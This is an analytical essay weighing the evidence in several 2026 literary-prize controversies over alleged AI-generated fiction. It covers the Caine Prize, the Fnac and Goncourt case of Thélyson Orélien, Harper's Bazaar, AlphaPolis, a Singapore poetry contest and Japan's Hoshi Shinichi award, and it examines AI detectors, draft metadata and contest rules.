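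In an interview with Mutsaka the next day, he suggested that detection technology was biased against people writing about their own cultures, but admitted that he was "not too well versed" in it. The prize's organisers had already told the BBC that he would send them documentation of his drafts.

### What the reviewers did

The Caine Prize opened its review on 11 October, the day the article appeared. Susi Owusu, its interim director, led it under what the prize called a risk management framework. Wakatama told NPR that the prize had called on experts it knew, "both from our own ranks and from outside".

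Wakatama had told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine", and the prize decided not to use detection software such as Pangram in its review. On *Front Row*, however, she accepted that AI might help to check entries but objected to using it as "a final arbiter". She was wrong to describe Pangram as "not yet tested". Vara's article had cited a test by researchers at the Free University of Brussels, in which Pangram made no errors on English texts by non-native speakers. The researchers recommended treating a detector's result as a first reason to investigate further, which is close to Wakatama's position.

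The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the 2026 judging panel and *The Shallow Tales Review*. The judges had seen only the published story, so they could explain why they chose it but knew nothing about how he wrote it. The magazine's editors were better placed to discuss that because they had dealt with Kundizeza in 2025. He had said that the story went through the usual editorial process, which tends to produce emails and corrected copies. According to the Caine Prize, author and publisher both supplied documents showing how the story developed.

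An independent investigator specialising in cyber security and digital forensics then analysed the drafts' metadata. Kundizeza had created four Word documents before the final submission, which together represented "up to 27 hours of writing/editing". He worked on the story from April 2025, when he had the idea, to June 2025. During that time he had "considerable communication" with the poet who inspired it.

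On 11 November, the trustees announced that they had found no evidence that generative AI produced the story. They added that detectors alone are not a reliable way to decide who wrote something. Kundizeza kept the award, and the board declared the matter closed. It also announced new measures for the 2027 prize, including AI declarations.

### What the evidence shows about the story

The dates help Kundizeza most. He finished the story in June 2025, almost a year before the Commonwealth scandal and 16 months before anyone publicly accused him. A writer who had secretly used a model that spring would have had little reason to fake a series of drafts at the time. Faking them in October 2026 would have meant backdating the files, which a forensic investigator would check for. Other people also had records. The magazine had dealt with him in 2025, and Gantsho could confirm or contradict what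 he told the reviewers about their exchanges.

The hours also count in his favour. A person can paste a finished story from a chatbot into Word in a minute, and tidying it might take an afternoon. But the figure may overstate how long he worked. It probably comes from the editing time that Word records in each file, which can keep increasing while a document is open and nobody is typing. The prize wrote "up to" 27 hours, whereas NPR reported a total of 27. Even if Kundizeza worked for only nine hours, that is far more than copying would need.

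This makes it hard to argue that he just asked a model for a story and submitted what it produced. A sceptic could argue instead that Kundizeza spent many hours reworking sentences that a model had supplied. That would fit the metadata, but it fits the Pangram score less well. The longer he spent rewriting a model's prose, the more of his own wording the story should contain, and Pangram found almost none.

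If the review is right, Pangram misclassified nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", although it had classified 25 earlier winners and Kundizeza's own 2021 story as human-written. This is less improbable than it sounds, because the segments of a story are not independent tests. If something about the story's style caused an error on the first page, it would probably have caused the same error on every other page.

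The main gap in the published evidence is the text of the drafts. Metadata can show when a file was created and how long it was open. It can't show how good the prose was at the start. Four drafts that develop from rough notes into a story would be strong evidence of a human writer, but the same number of drafts and hours would mean much less if the first file already contained nearly finished prose. The reviewers presumably know which they saw, but they didn't describe how the text changed between drafts.

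They could also have tested Pangram by running all four drafts through it. If it had flagged passages that visibly grew out of Kundizeza's own notes, they would have had direct evidence of a false positive. If the AI fraction had jumped between two drafts, they would have known which changes to ask him about. Because they didn't use the detector at all, they set the score aside without explaining it.

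The finding of "no evidence" also depends on how thorough the search was. Examining files can turn up evidence, as it reportedly did when Boréal had Thélyson Orélien's files reviewed, although Orélien denies that AI wrote any of his sentences. But text copied from a chatbot may leave no obvious mark in a Word document. The trustees mentioned examining only the drafts and the correspondence, not any accounts Kundizeza may have with AI companies. Like the Commonwealth Foundation, they did not define what counted as using AI, so their finding may not cover lighter help, although Kundizeza's own denial was broader.

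As with the Commonwealth review, outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The Caine Prize did not include the full forensic report or name the investigator on the page announcing the result, and the rest of the review was internal. Before the review finished, Wakatama had also told Vara that if she asked Kundizeza for the truth and he said yes, "I am going to believe you". That was generous to a writer under attack, but it made an outside account of the evidence more necessary.

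Even so, the trustees gave specific facts that someone could in principle check, and the critics have since produced nothing comparable. The case against Kundizeza still consists of one detector's score and some readers' impressions of his style.

### After the clearance

In *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, Kundizeza told Mutsaka (2026) that he was "relieved" but thought the affair "was not necessary in the first place". The prize planned to celebrate with him in Zimbabwe before the end of the year.

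*The Atlantic* stood by its decision to publish. It told NPR by email that it did not "take lightly" the suggestion that a professional writer's work could be AI-generated. But it argued that raising the possibility was in the public interest because one of the most accurate detectors had rated this story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. In the passages NPR quoted, the magazine did not address the drafts or the 27 hours. Its argument is based on what it knew in October, before the November findings added more evidence.

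Two days after the clearance, Aromolaran (2026) complained in *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?* that the debate over the allegations had ignored a more fundamental question, and that African literary circles had yet to rethink old assumptions about authenticity.

Kundizeza meanwhile kept giving interviews about the accusation. He had been the winner for only five days when the article came out. Brittle Paper's *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy* (2026), an interview by Ainehi Edoro and Tahzeeb Akram from 19 November, was presented as a chance to reclaim the moment. CNN had also interviewed him by the end of the month.

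Kundizeza convinced the people who examined his files, so the headline of CNN's *An impossible argument to win* (2026) is only partly true of his case. But convincing them took a month, drafts he happened to have kept, and the cooperation of the magazine that had published the story. Other people are harder to convince because a detector's score comes with no reasoning that a writer could rebut. Kundizeza can explain that a scene comes from his childhood, but the score for that scene will stay the same. He told NPR that some people were still "holding on to that Pangram", and that anyone who argues with a detector now looks "anti-tech".

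## The Fnac novel prize and the Goncourt longlist

Thélyson Orélien won the Fnac novel prize on 21 September 2026 with *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"). Four days later, the Académie Goncourt removed the book from its longlist, and in October his Quebec publisher, Boréal, dropped him.

Most of the 2026 disputes concerned short stories, but the one in which institutions acted against an accused prizewinner concerned a novel. The Académie and Boréal relied on very different evidence. Orélien denies that a machine created any sentence of the book, though he has admitted using AI for research.

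### The award and the accusation

Orélien, 38, is a Quebec writer, poet and critic of Haitian origin. His first novel, which draws on his own life, follows a man who leaves gang-ridden Haiti and travels through Brazil, Central America and the Darién jungle to reach Canada. Boréal published it in spring 2026, and the Paris publisher Grasset brought it out in France on 19 August. Grasset reportedly paid €300,000 for the French rights, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*.

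The Fnac prize, now in its 25th year, is the first big event of the *rentrée littéraire*, the season beginning in late August when French publishers release many of their most important novels. In *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac*, Muratore (2026) interviewed the winner for Fnac's own magazine on the day of the award. Orélien argued that literature becomes politically committed when it refuses to look away. His book was already a bestseller and was on the lists for the Goncourt, the Femina and the Médicis, three of the main French autumn prizes.

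The same day, an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Denounce your Claude") posted that Orélien had written the novel "almost entirely" with AI, as quoted by Bock (2026) in *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*. The account had 92 followers at the time. Two days later, 24matins reported that the post had more than 1,000 shares and over three million views.

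The Montreal newspaper *La Presse* soon interviewed the essayist Samuel Fitoussi as the man behind the accusation. The interview is among the headlines White (2026) collected in *Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection*.

### The conflicting detector results

The account said it had run extracts from the novel through Pangram. This is weaker evidence than the tests of the Commonwealth and Caine winners, because critics could check those short stories in full. An accuser who chooses the extracts may pick the most suspicious ones, even without meaning to, and a high score on a few pages doesn't show that AI wrote almost all of a novel.

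According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), Pangram's maker said he had no doubt that AI was present in the text, but accepted that the results come from statistical analysis and carry some uncertainty. He was defending his own product, and his claim that AI was present is weaker than the claim in the post.

Agence France-Presse then tested passages itself. InVID-WeVerify, a verification tool that the agency helped create, rated them very probably human-written. The agency also tried seven other services, whose results for a single extract ranged from 0% to 100%, including 7%, 53% and 59%.

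At least some of these tools must have been badly wrong about that extract. Their disagreement doesn't rule out that AI wrote the novel, however, because detectors differ greatly in quality. A tool that misses most machine-written prose will give a low score whoever wrote the passage, so its 0% is weak evidence of human authorship. A flag is stronger evidence when it comes from a tool that almost never flags human prose. Without each tool's error rates on French literary fiction, nobody can tell which results to trust.

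The percentages may not measure the same thing. Pangram's AI fraction is a share of the text, whereas 24matins described the figures from the agency's test as probabilities. A score of 53% could mean that a tool classified about half of the passage as AI-generated, or that it gave the whole passage a roughly even chance of being AI-generated.

### The first responses

Orélien immediately rejected the accusation. He told the newspaper *Libération* that he had no reason to have a machine write a book, and that some detectors work better on classical French traditions than on Haitian and Caribbean rhythms. He also called the campaign against him racially motivated and promised a file that would prove he wrote the novel himself.

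His explanation about rhythm is possible, and somebody could test it by running Haitian novels from before 2022 through Pangram. If Pangram classed them all as human, the explanation would look much weaker.

Another headline in White's collection, from the Quebec broadcaster TVA, noted that Orélien had warned about the dangers of AI before the controversy. That warning is no better evidence than Jamir Nazir's enthusiasm for AI was in the Commonwealth case, because people who publicly worry about a technology often use it themselves.

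Grasset condemned the accusations as malicious and expressed total confidence in its author. On the television channel BFM, it spoke of a conspiracy theory and argued that detectors are themselves AI systems that can reach absurd conclusions. Grasset could not have known that the accusations were false. It had paid a large sum for a finished manuscript from another publisher, and it made these statements within two days of the post, too soon for a serious check of how Orélien wrote the book.

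Boréal was more careful from the start, saying that it took the allegations seriously but had full confidence in Orélien's work. It had suspended the book's promotion by 24 September, according to a *Journal de Québec* report of that date in White's list, although Agence France-Presse dated the decision to Friday 25 September. At about the same time, the book fair in Estrie, a region of Quebec, withdrew his title of guest of honour. The suspension was a precaution, as Boréal continued to stand by the novel and had not yet made a judgment on who wrote it.

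### The Académie Goncourt's decision

The Prix Goncourt pays its winner about €10 but can raise a book's sales by hundreds of thousands of copies, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026). The Académie, a group of writers chaired by the novelist Philippe Claudel, put Orélien's book on its longlist of 16 novels on 2 September and withdrew it on 25 September.

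The Académie gave two grounds for withdrawing the novel, which Blick's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien* (2026) quotes at length. It stated as fact that Orélien had committed plagiarism over the years, which had just come to light. It also cited the "convergent" result of analyses by credible researchers and journalists, which indicated that the novel was "in all likelihood very largely" the product of AI.

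The Académie also wanted to send a "clear message" that it does not endorse texts generated with the help of AI. This position could also cover a book in which AI played only a small part. The Académie could therefore have excluded the novel without claiming that a machine wrote most of it, which is much harder to prove than some use of AI.

The agreement among the analyses is also weaker evidence than it seems. The original accusation relied on the detector Pangram, and an analysis using it helped spread the story. Researchers and journalists who run the same program on the same book should get similar results, so their agreement is very little evidence that the program is right. It would be much stronger evidence if they had used different methods, such as comparing the novel's style with Orélien's earlier prose.

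Claudel later made a stronger claim when he defended the decision on French radio on 23 October. The headline of RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) quotes him as saying that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector was used. This is wrong as a statement about detectors in general, because Agence France-Presse had found results from one end of the scale to the other, and 24matins had published them two days before the Académie acted. Claudel may have meant only the analyses that the Académie consulted, and those may well have agreed. But in that case the Académie either didn't know about the conflicting tests or decided that they didn't count, and it should have explained which.

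The claim was probably more convincing than it would have been in September, because Claudel spoke two days after Boréal announced that AI had played a part in the novel. The announcement gave listeners a new reason to believe the Académie had been right, but the Académie did not have that evidence when it decided.

The Académie Goncourt could also have waited until 6 October, when it was already due to shorten the list. It kept eight novels that day, as reported in Lui Magazine's *L'Académie Goncourt dévoile sa deuxième sélection* (2026). By then it might have seen some of the file that Orélien had promised, or it could have left his book out without giving a reason. A literary jury doesn't owe any novel a place on its list, and doubt about a book's origin is a reasonable ground for preferring another. Publicly describing a named author's novel as mostly machine-made is more serious and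 needs better evidence.

The Académie would probably say that staying silent during the season's biggest literary scandal would have looked evasive, and that keeping the book on the list for eleven more days would have harmed the prize. Those are reasons to act quickly, but they don't explain why the Académie had to say how much of the book AI had written.

### Plagiarism in earlier texts

The evidence of plagiarism is much stronger than the detector scores, but it concerns other texts. *La Presse* reported on 23 September that a newspaper column Orélien published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article *The Philippine Star* had published several days earlier. Radio-Canada found that one of his novellas, which had won an audience prize in 2010, contained phrases from *Le matin des magiciens*, a 1960 book by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier.

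Anyone can check findings like these by comparing two texts, which isn't possible with a detector score. Chauvin reported that in mid-October Orélien admitted plagiarism in old newspaper columns but still denied that AI wrote the novel.

Both texts appeared years before ChatGPT, so they are not direct evidence of whether he used AI. But they make his unsupported denial less credible than the same denial from a writer with a clean record, because publishing other people's sentences as his own broke the same kind of trust that juries place in prize entrants. The known cases are 13 and 16 years old, though, and many people who copied an article in their twenties would not go on to fake a novel.

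Journalists found the old texts because they went looking after the AI accusation. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, complains that the plagiarism and the AI accusation were then mixed up, and also sees a racial history behind the suspicion. The complaint about mixing is largely fair, because the Académie put the plagiarism and the AI analyses into a single justification, and nobody outside can tell whether either would have been enough. Its "clear message" was entirely about AI, which suggests that AI was the main reason and that the plagiarism made the decision easier. Claudel cited both again in October.

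It is easier to tell what led to each of Boréal's decisions. Boréal suspended promotion at most two days after *La Presse* published its findings, so the plagiarism may have contributed to that step. But it then kept working with Orélien for nearly four more weeks, including after he admitted the copying. When it broke with him, it cited the use of AI and his assurances to the contrary.

### The missing drafts

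Boréal told La Presse Canadienne that it had supported Orélien as he gathered evidence (Glorieux, 2026, *Allégations d'IA*). For a while he seemed likely to respond as the Commonwealth and Caine winners had, who answered a detector's score with files and dates.

On 13 October he published "Ce roman que j'ai écrit" ("This novel that I wrote"), where he recounted the making of the book and described his treatment as harassment, according to Leral.net's *Thélyson Orélien répond aux accusations d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle dans son roman* (2026). The next day he told Agence France-Presse that no sentence in the book "was created by a machine". But by 17 October he had given up trying to document the novel's origins.

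Chauvin said he couldn't produce intermediate versions or drafts from before the autumn of 2025. He had submitted the manuscript on 12 September 2025, so files from that autumn could show how he and his editors revised the novel, but not how he first wrote it.

Orélien had promised proof and had his publisher's help, so his failure to provide any counts against him, though only moderately. A novel usually takes many months, and most novelists leave something behind, such as a chapter emailed to a friend, an automatic backup or a page of notes. Kundizeza could show four dated drafts of a short story. But missing drafts don't prove that a machine wrote a book, because some writers overwrite a single file every day, and computers get lost or replaced.

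### Boréal's review of the working files

Boréal commissioned an independent technical examination of the working files Orélien had supplied. On 21 October it announced that the results, received that week, showed traces of AI tags in the metadata of "certain documents". It said it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books.

A tag is a short label that software writes into a file. An AI tool can leave a tag in a document it creates or edits, and text copied from a web page can bring hidden code with it. A reader of the printed book would never see any of this, and an author may not know it is there.

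This evidence is better than a detector score in one important respect, because it doesn't depend on prose style. A human writer can happen to write like a chatbot, but is much less likely to leave an AI tool's label in a file by chance.

The finding is also more credible because it went against Boréal's interests. Like the organisers of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes, Boréal had reason to hope that its author was innocent, since it could lose a bestseller, but it found against him anyway. It may have wanted a way out after a month of bad publicity, but it had spent most of that month defending him.

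The tags do not show how much of the novel AI wrote, and Boréal said it didn't know. They could come from something as minor as a chatbot's background notes about the Darién, pasted into a working file. If the tagged files date from after the submission, AI may have been used only during revision.

If the tags were attached to particular passages, the examiners could have compared those passages with the printed text to see whether any of the wording survived. A tag on a whole file would not allow this comparison, and Boréal referred only to traces in some documents.

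Orélien's publisher, Boréal, said new evidence indicated that AI had been used "in the writing process", although he had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI to create the novel, according to the agency text in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). Boréal considered that assurance disproved and said it could not continue working with him. It also asked the public for restraint and an end to the personal attacks.

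Boréal therefore ended the relationship over broken trust, which it could do without knowing who wrote each sentence. Its finding supports the part of the Académie's September claim that AI was involved. It doesn't establish that the novel was "very largely" AI's work, and it gives no support to the original post's claim of "almost entirely".

### Orélien's admission and the book's position

Orélien changed his account the day Boréal dropped him. He acknowledged using AI to do "research", according to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026).

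This doesn't strictly contradict his statement of 14 October, since a writer can research a novel with a chatbot and still compose every sentence. It could also explain the tags, if he copied a chatbot's answers into his working documents. It is harder to reconcile with the assurances that Boréal described, unless he thought of research as separate from creating the book, as some writers probably do. But he had been answering questions about AI for a month and would have been much more believable if he had mentioned the research before the experts reported on his files.

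Chauvin wrote on 22 October that the case now raised legal questions for the French publisher Grasset, which had promised its "absolute trust" in September. It is unclear whether Grasset has since changed its position. It is harder for Grasset than for Boréal to treat the matter as a breach of trust between author and publisher, because Grasset had publicly called the accusation a conspiracy theory.

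It is also unclear what Fnac has decided about its award. The choice is awkward because the chain also sells the novel. Taking the prize back would mean overruling a panel of 800 readers and booksellers because of a finding that doesn't establish how much of the book AI wrote. If the award stands, the 2026 winner will remain a book that its Quebec publisher refuses to reprint.

The scandal did not immediately hurt sales. The novel was number one in the French charts after its exclusion from the Goncourt list, ahead of the popular novelist Marc Levy, according to an article that Chauvin links to. Some booksellers kept recommending it, and one said in franceinfo's *Je l'ai beaucoup aimé, j'assume de le proposer* that they had liked the book very much and were happy to stand by it.

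By the end of October, some commentators had stopped asking whether AI wrote the book. In *L'Intelligence Artificielle, nègre ultime*, whose title uses an old and offensive French term for a ghostwriter, Brighelli (2026) treated Fitoussi's "hasty and convincing" inquiry as proof that Orélien had substantial help from AI, and asked why anyone should mind when so many books are written by someone other than the named author. But Boréal's review could not establish that the help was substantial, and Orélien has admitted only to using AI for research.

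## Three smaller contests: Harper's Bazaar, AlphaPolis and a Singapore poetry prize

Three smaller contests ended differently from the big prizes and from one another. *Harper's Bazaar* in Britain apparently made no public comment in the weeks after an AI detector flagged its 2026 winner. The Japanese publisher AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition of a winning novel whose author had said AI made most of it. In Singapore, a group for migrant writers withdrew its list of all eight winners because of three poems.

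### "Back and Forth" in *Harper's Bazaar*

The British edition of *Harper's Bazaar*, a fashion magazine, runs an annual short story competition. In June 2026 it published the latest winner, "Back and Forth" by Kavyta Kay, about a woman's adolescence in Mauritius in 1999 and her adult life in London in 2026. The prize was two nights at a hotel on the island that inspired Agatha Christie's *And Then There Were None*, according to *Letter from a Reader 7.7.26* (Harayda, 2026).

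Readers soon noticed that Pangram gave the story an AI fraction of 100%. UnHerd credits the discovery to Nabeel Qureshi, who had started the accusation against Jamir Nazir in May. This makes the score slightly weaker evidence, because someone who has just become known for spotting one AI story will probably test others, and the public will mostly hear about the high scores. If people ran dozens of prize-winning stories through Pangram that summer, they were more likely to get at least one false positive than if they had tested only this one.

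Harayda and UnHerd both thought the text itself showed that the story was AI-generated. It opens with a tree that "knew before she did", and Harayda found the rest slick but flat, much like a chatbot's response to a request for 1,500 words on the subject. UnHerd listed the wise tree among several clichés about the non-Western world and treated the Pangram score as proof, which it isn't. Both critics wrote after the score was public, and neither had drafts, files or an admission to support it. Clichés about trees are also easy to find in fiction from before 2022.

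The novelist Ruth Ozeki, one of the judges, had a higher opinion of the story. When the magazine published it, she said that it evokes "two parallel worlds", with two trees, two countries and two opposing sets of values. Readers who find the story schematic may well be reacting to the same symmetry that others admire.

The contest has relied on trust, like the larger prizes. NAWE's *Harper's Bazaar Short Story Competition 2021* asked for original, unpublished stories of up to 2,200 words from adults living in the UK. Writers Online's *Creative writing prize* (2021) gave the limit as 2,000 words and listed entry as free. In early 2021, "original" meant that the entrant had not copied the story, because ChatGPT would not be released for more than a year. It is unclear whether the magazine had added anything about AI by 2026, and therefore which rule, if any, an entrant would have broken by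 using a model.

The magazine was better placed to investigate than the Commonwealth Foundation, which had thousands of entries and five winners in different parts of the world. The 2023 edition drew hundreds of entries, and its six judges picked the winner after lunch and a "spirited debate" at Claridge's, a London hotel, according to Harper's Bazaar's *Short & sharp* (2023). One judge, the journalist Erica Wagner, later interviewed Nazir about how he writes. In 2026 the magazine had only one author to question, who lived in the same country if the residence rule still applied. It could also follow the example of the Foundation, which had just asked its winners for drafts and dated notes.

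If *Harper's Bazaar* did anything similar, it did so privately. UnHerd reported on 4 July that the magazine had issued no statement, and Harayda wrote three days later that none of the six judges appeared to have commented. No later statement from the magazine or the judges has come to light, nor has any reply from Kay, who has not publicly admitted or denied using AI. People stay silent under accusation for many reasons, including legal advice and the hope that the accusation will be forgotten, so the silence is not further evidence beyond the score.

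### The AlphaPolis fantasy award

The AlphaPolis case is easier to judge because the main evidence came from the author. AlphaPolis publishes manga and light novels, a kind of short popular fiction, and also hosts novels online. In 2025 its 18th Fantasy Novel Awards gave both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award to *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* (one English version of a very long title). The novel is an *isekai*, a story in which someone from ordinary life ends up in another world. Here, an overworked office employee wins the adoration of a head knight and an emperor.

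According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of the novel. No accused winner of the Commonwealth, Caine or Fnac prizes has made a similar admission. It leaves little doubt that the novel counts as AI-generated, so AlphaPolis only had to decide how to respond.

AlphaPolis changed its contest guidelines to exclude AI-generated works on 18 November 2025, after the contest had ended. The publisher then cancelled the planned book and manga adaptation because the winning novel did not meet the new guidelines, Zotomayor reports in *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*.

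The author lost the commercial deal that came with the two awards, but AlphaPolis does not seem to have revoked the awards themselves. When Zotomayor wrote, the novel was still free to read on the publisher's site, where a label marked it as a contest winner. *Award-Winning AI Literature* found reports of the cancellations but no confirmation that the publisher had formally withdrawn either title.

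This combination is odd but makes some sense. The author had apparently broken no rule about AI at the time of entry, so there was little basis for taking the awards away. Publishing the book was a separate decision. Zotomayor suggests that AlphaPolis was worried about a sharp rise in AI-generated work on its platform and about rights. A publisher normally pays for the exclusive right to sell a text. If the law doesn't recognise anyone as the author of machine-written passages, the publisher may be unable to stop other people from copying them, which is a serious problem for a book meant to lead to a manga series.

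Many Japanese literary prizes had no rules about AI at the time. A month before AlphaPolis acted, Satomi (2025), a novelist who judges a prize for young writers at Kanazawa University, wrote about AI-written entries in *小説部門：講評* ("Fiction Section: Judge's Comments"). Satomi called them a "grey zone" because the prize's rules did not cover them and very few Japanese prizes expressly allowed them. Satomi added that judges can't catch every kind of cheating and so have to assume good faith. The AlphaPolis author could reasonably have also considered AI-written entries a grey zone and entered.

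Other Japanese contests were growing quickly too. The Asia Business Daily reports that a mystery contest run by the publisher Takarajimasha received 731 entries, 60% more than the year before. Entries to Kadokawa's Dengeki Novel Prize, for light novels, rose by 40% to 5,088, and those to Shinchosha's prize for new writers rose by 30% to 3,518. People in publishing think AI has made it easier for amateurs to finish a manuscript. The figures fit that explanation, but nobody has counted how many of the extra entries involved AI.

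AlphaPolis did not oppose all uses of AI. In September 2025, two months before the new rule, it launched "Novel AI Proofreading", a tool that checks for typos and misused idioms. Zotomayor infers that the publisher objects to AI that generates prose but is happy with AI that helps a writer. That is probably right, but this novel was too far toward generated prose to show where the publisher draws the line. The rule would be much harder to apply to a writer who let a model rewrite every second paragraph.

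The manga publisher Shueisha disqualified an AI-generated entry before it could win. In February 2026 the manga, *NTR Kaeshi*, was leading one of Shueisha's contests for newcomers and looked likely to earn a publishing deal. Contest staff emailed the author that the entry was invalid because Shueisha's platform Jump+ doesn't publish AI-generated manga, according to Amber V in *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga*. Shueisha also left the existing chapters online, but since it hadn't yet given the manga a prize, it didn't have to explain giving an award to a work it wouldn't publish.

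### Migrant Writers of Singapore

Migrant Writers of Singapore is a group that migrant workers join to take part in literary events and volunteer for them. On 2 September 2024 it invited poems on the theme "Embracing Empathy" for its Migrant Literature Festival, and it announced eight winners later that month. The top three were due to receive cash, and the other five were due to receive books. All eight were due to recite their poems at the National Library on 13 October.

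On 23 September the group recalled the list. The New Paper's *3 submissions to poetry competition were AI-generated* (2024) called it the first case of its kind in Singapore. Other entrants and some of the group's own volunteers had raised concerns after seeing the winners. The organisers then checked the poems with two AI detectors, Scribbr and QuillBot, and concluded that AI had generated three of the winning entries. The tools also flagged a sizeable number of the other submissions.

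The detectors therefore had a larger role here than in the Commonwealth and Caine reviews. In those reviews, a detector's score started the dispute and the organisers looked for other evidence, whereas in Singapore people became suspicious first and the organisers used detectors to confirm the suspicion. They published their conclusion while still arranging to speak to the three poets. The New Paper neither named the poets nor reported any reply from them, so it is not publicly known whether they would have accepted or disputed the conclusion.

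The best reason to doubt the detectors came from the group's spokeswoman, who said some entrants might have used translation, grammar or spell-checking software, and the detectors might have mistaken the result for AI-generated text. This was a real possibility, because the contest required English and entrants often speak another language at home. QuillBot is mainly a writing and paraphrasing service, so an entrant could have edited a poem with one of its tools and then failed a check by its detector.

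Such an entrant would be AI-assisted at most, and would probably be surprised to have the poem called "generated". Poems also give a detector few words to work with. QuillBot and Pangram have since given conflicting results on a much longer text, Nazir's Commonwealth story. Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026) reports that QuillBot gave a zero per cent likelihood that a machine wrote it. At least one of the two tools was therefore badly wrong.

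The three poems may still have been written by AI. The complaints came from people who knew the contest, and some of them may have known the poets' other work or their English, which would be better evidence than either tool. But the organisers did not publish the complaints in detail or give the scores. They could have invited each poet to explain the poem and show how it began before telling the public that AI had written it, since there were only three poets to see and the festival was almost three weeks away.

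The rules didn't help either, because they required only that submissions be "original works" in English. *The New Paper* reported that participants who had disregarded the guidelines faced a ban from future contests. The group's spokeswoman told *The Straits Times*, a Singapore newspaper, that future contests would explicitly exclude AI-generated writing. In promising this, she tacitly admitted that the old wording wasn't clear enough, which makes a ban look harsh for anyone who had used AI only to correct their grammar.

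The rules Sing Lit Station posted for a poetry contest about Singapore's Sembawang Shipyard are more explicit. They require work "created solely by the participant" and forbid "the use of AI". Read literally, this would exclude even a poem that someone had only translated or corrected with an AI tool. The migrant writers' group seemed to want a gentler rule, since its spokeswoman said readers could appreciate a poem's thoughts and emotions even if its English had errors. Telling entrants this in advance might prevent more AI use than a ban would, because people who fear losing marks for mistakes have a reason to let software rewrite their work.

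### Who paid for the decisions

In Singapore, all eight winners lost their places, including five whom nobody had accused and who had apparently done nothing wrong. The three judges agreed to reassess the entries, and the organisers promised a new list. No such list has come to light, so it isn't clear whether the five got their prizes back or who read at the festival.

Withdrawing everything was still defensible. Removing only the three poems would have left places that other entrants deserved a chance to fill, and the detectors had also flagged many of the remaining submissions. A few months later, the website Poetry.com replaced only the winners. *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that the site decided the winners of its November and December 2024 contests had made their poems "with assistance" from AI, named new winners and redistributed the prizes. This approach spares the other entrants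 a second round of judging, but it works only if the organiser is sure that the new winners didn't use AI.

The author bore most of the loss at AlphaPolis. They had been open about using AI, but AlphaPolis cancelled their book and manga under a rule that did not exist when the contest took place. The author took this cheerfully, calling it a chance to become "freer and newer" and to make work that people could create only together with AI. The other finalists may have had more to complain about, because AlphaPolis left the awards in place and nobody else moved up to the Grand Prize. The decision also did little to encourage honesty, since a writer who had kept quiet about using AI might now have a published book.

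The silence from *Harper's Bazaar* has barely harmed the magazine, but Kay, the story's author, has had to live with the result. Nazir and Kundizeza went through unpleasant reviews, but the Commonwealth Foundation cleared Nazir in June and the Caine Prize's trustees cleared Kundizeza on 11 November. Kay has only the award and the score. If Kay wrote the story unaided, a short statement from the magazine that it had seen the drafts would have been worth far more than a weekend on Burgh Island. If a model wrote it, the magazine has never given an explanation to the other entrants, who probably numbered in the hundreds.

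## Prizes that allow AI or kept the award after it was disclosed

Some organisers have knowingly given prizes to AI-assisted fiction, or let an award stand after the winner described using a model, whereas AlphaPolis cancelled a book because AI had written most of it. Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award has the longest record of allowing AI. The newspaper publisher Nikkei opened the prize to machine entries when it founded it in 2013. Entrants were free to use AI and had less reason than most to hide it, so their cases are a good test of how informative disclosure is.

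### A prize open to computers and aliens

Shinichi Hoshi (1926–1997) wrote more than 1,000 very short stories, many of them science fiction. Entrants to the award submit a story of up to 10,000 Japanese characters, roughly 4,000 to 5,000 words in English. Hoshi's daughter Marina, who proposed the award, wanted the competition itself to be science fiction. She said it would accept entries from computers, space aliens and animals, as long as they wrote in Japanese, and called the idea "sort of a joke, but for real" in Gizmodo's *Japanese Science Fiction Writing Contest Open To Aliens And Computers*. The judges would learn who or what had written a story only after picking the winner, according to Mail & Guardian's *If Dan Brown can write, so can robots* (2014).

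For several years the award received hardly any AI entries. The novelist Motoko Arai, who judged the first round, recalls on the award's website (Nikkei, *第14回 日経「星新一賞」*, 2026) that AI fiction was still a dream at the time. In 2018 the organisers counted seven AI entries out of 2,209, and none reached the final selection, according to Dentsu-ho, a Japanese trade publication.

The first AI-assisted winner was "Are You There?" by Kamome Ashizawa, a data analyst, which received an Excellence Award in 2022. Ashizawa produced about 100 stories for the contest in three weeks and later said that AI keeps writing while people do other things or sleep, according to Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Deepens Over Japan ChatGPT Literature Award Win*. But *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, and that AI wrote most of the other hundred. The newspaper also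 suggests that Ashizawa used ChatGPT for the winner, but ChatGPT did not exist when the story was entered.

ChatGPT spread quickly in 2023, and the organisers asked Ashizawa to draft entry rules for AI-assisted stories. Marina Hoshi wrote in a message published by Nikkei that she believed they were the first such rules in the world.

For the 2026 round, Nikkei still accepted non-human entrants, but each needed a guardian or agent whom the organisers could contact. Nobody could enter more than one story, which ruled out Ashizawa's method of mass production. Nikkei also reserved the right to take back a prize if the story infringed copyright, even by accident. Accidental infringement is a bigger risk for someone using a language model, who may not recognise a sentence the model reproduced from its training data.

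### Three winners who used AI

Nikkei announced the results of that round on 20 February 2026. It counted 491 entries, or 23% of the total, as partly AI-created, up from 93 of 1,657 (6%) the year before. Three of the four winners in the general (adult) division had used AI at some stage, including Shamizui, who won the Grand Prix and one million yen.

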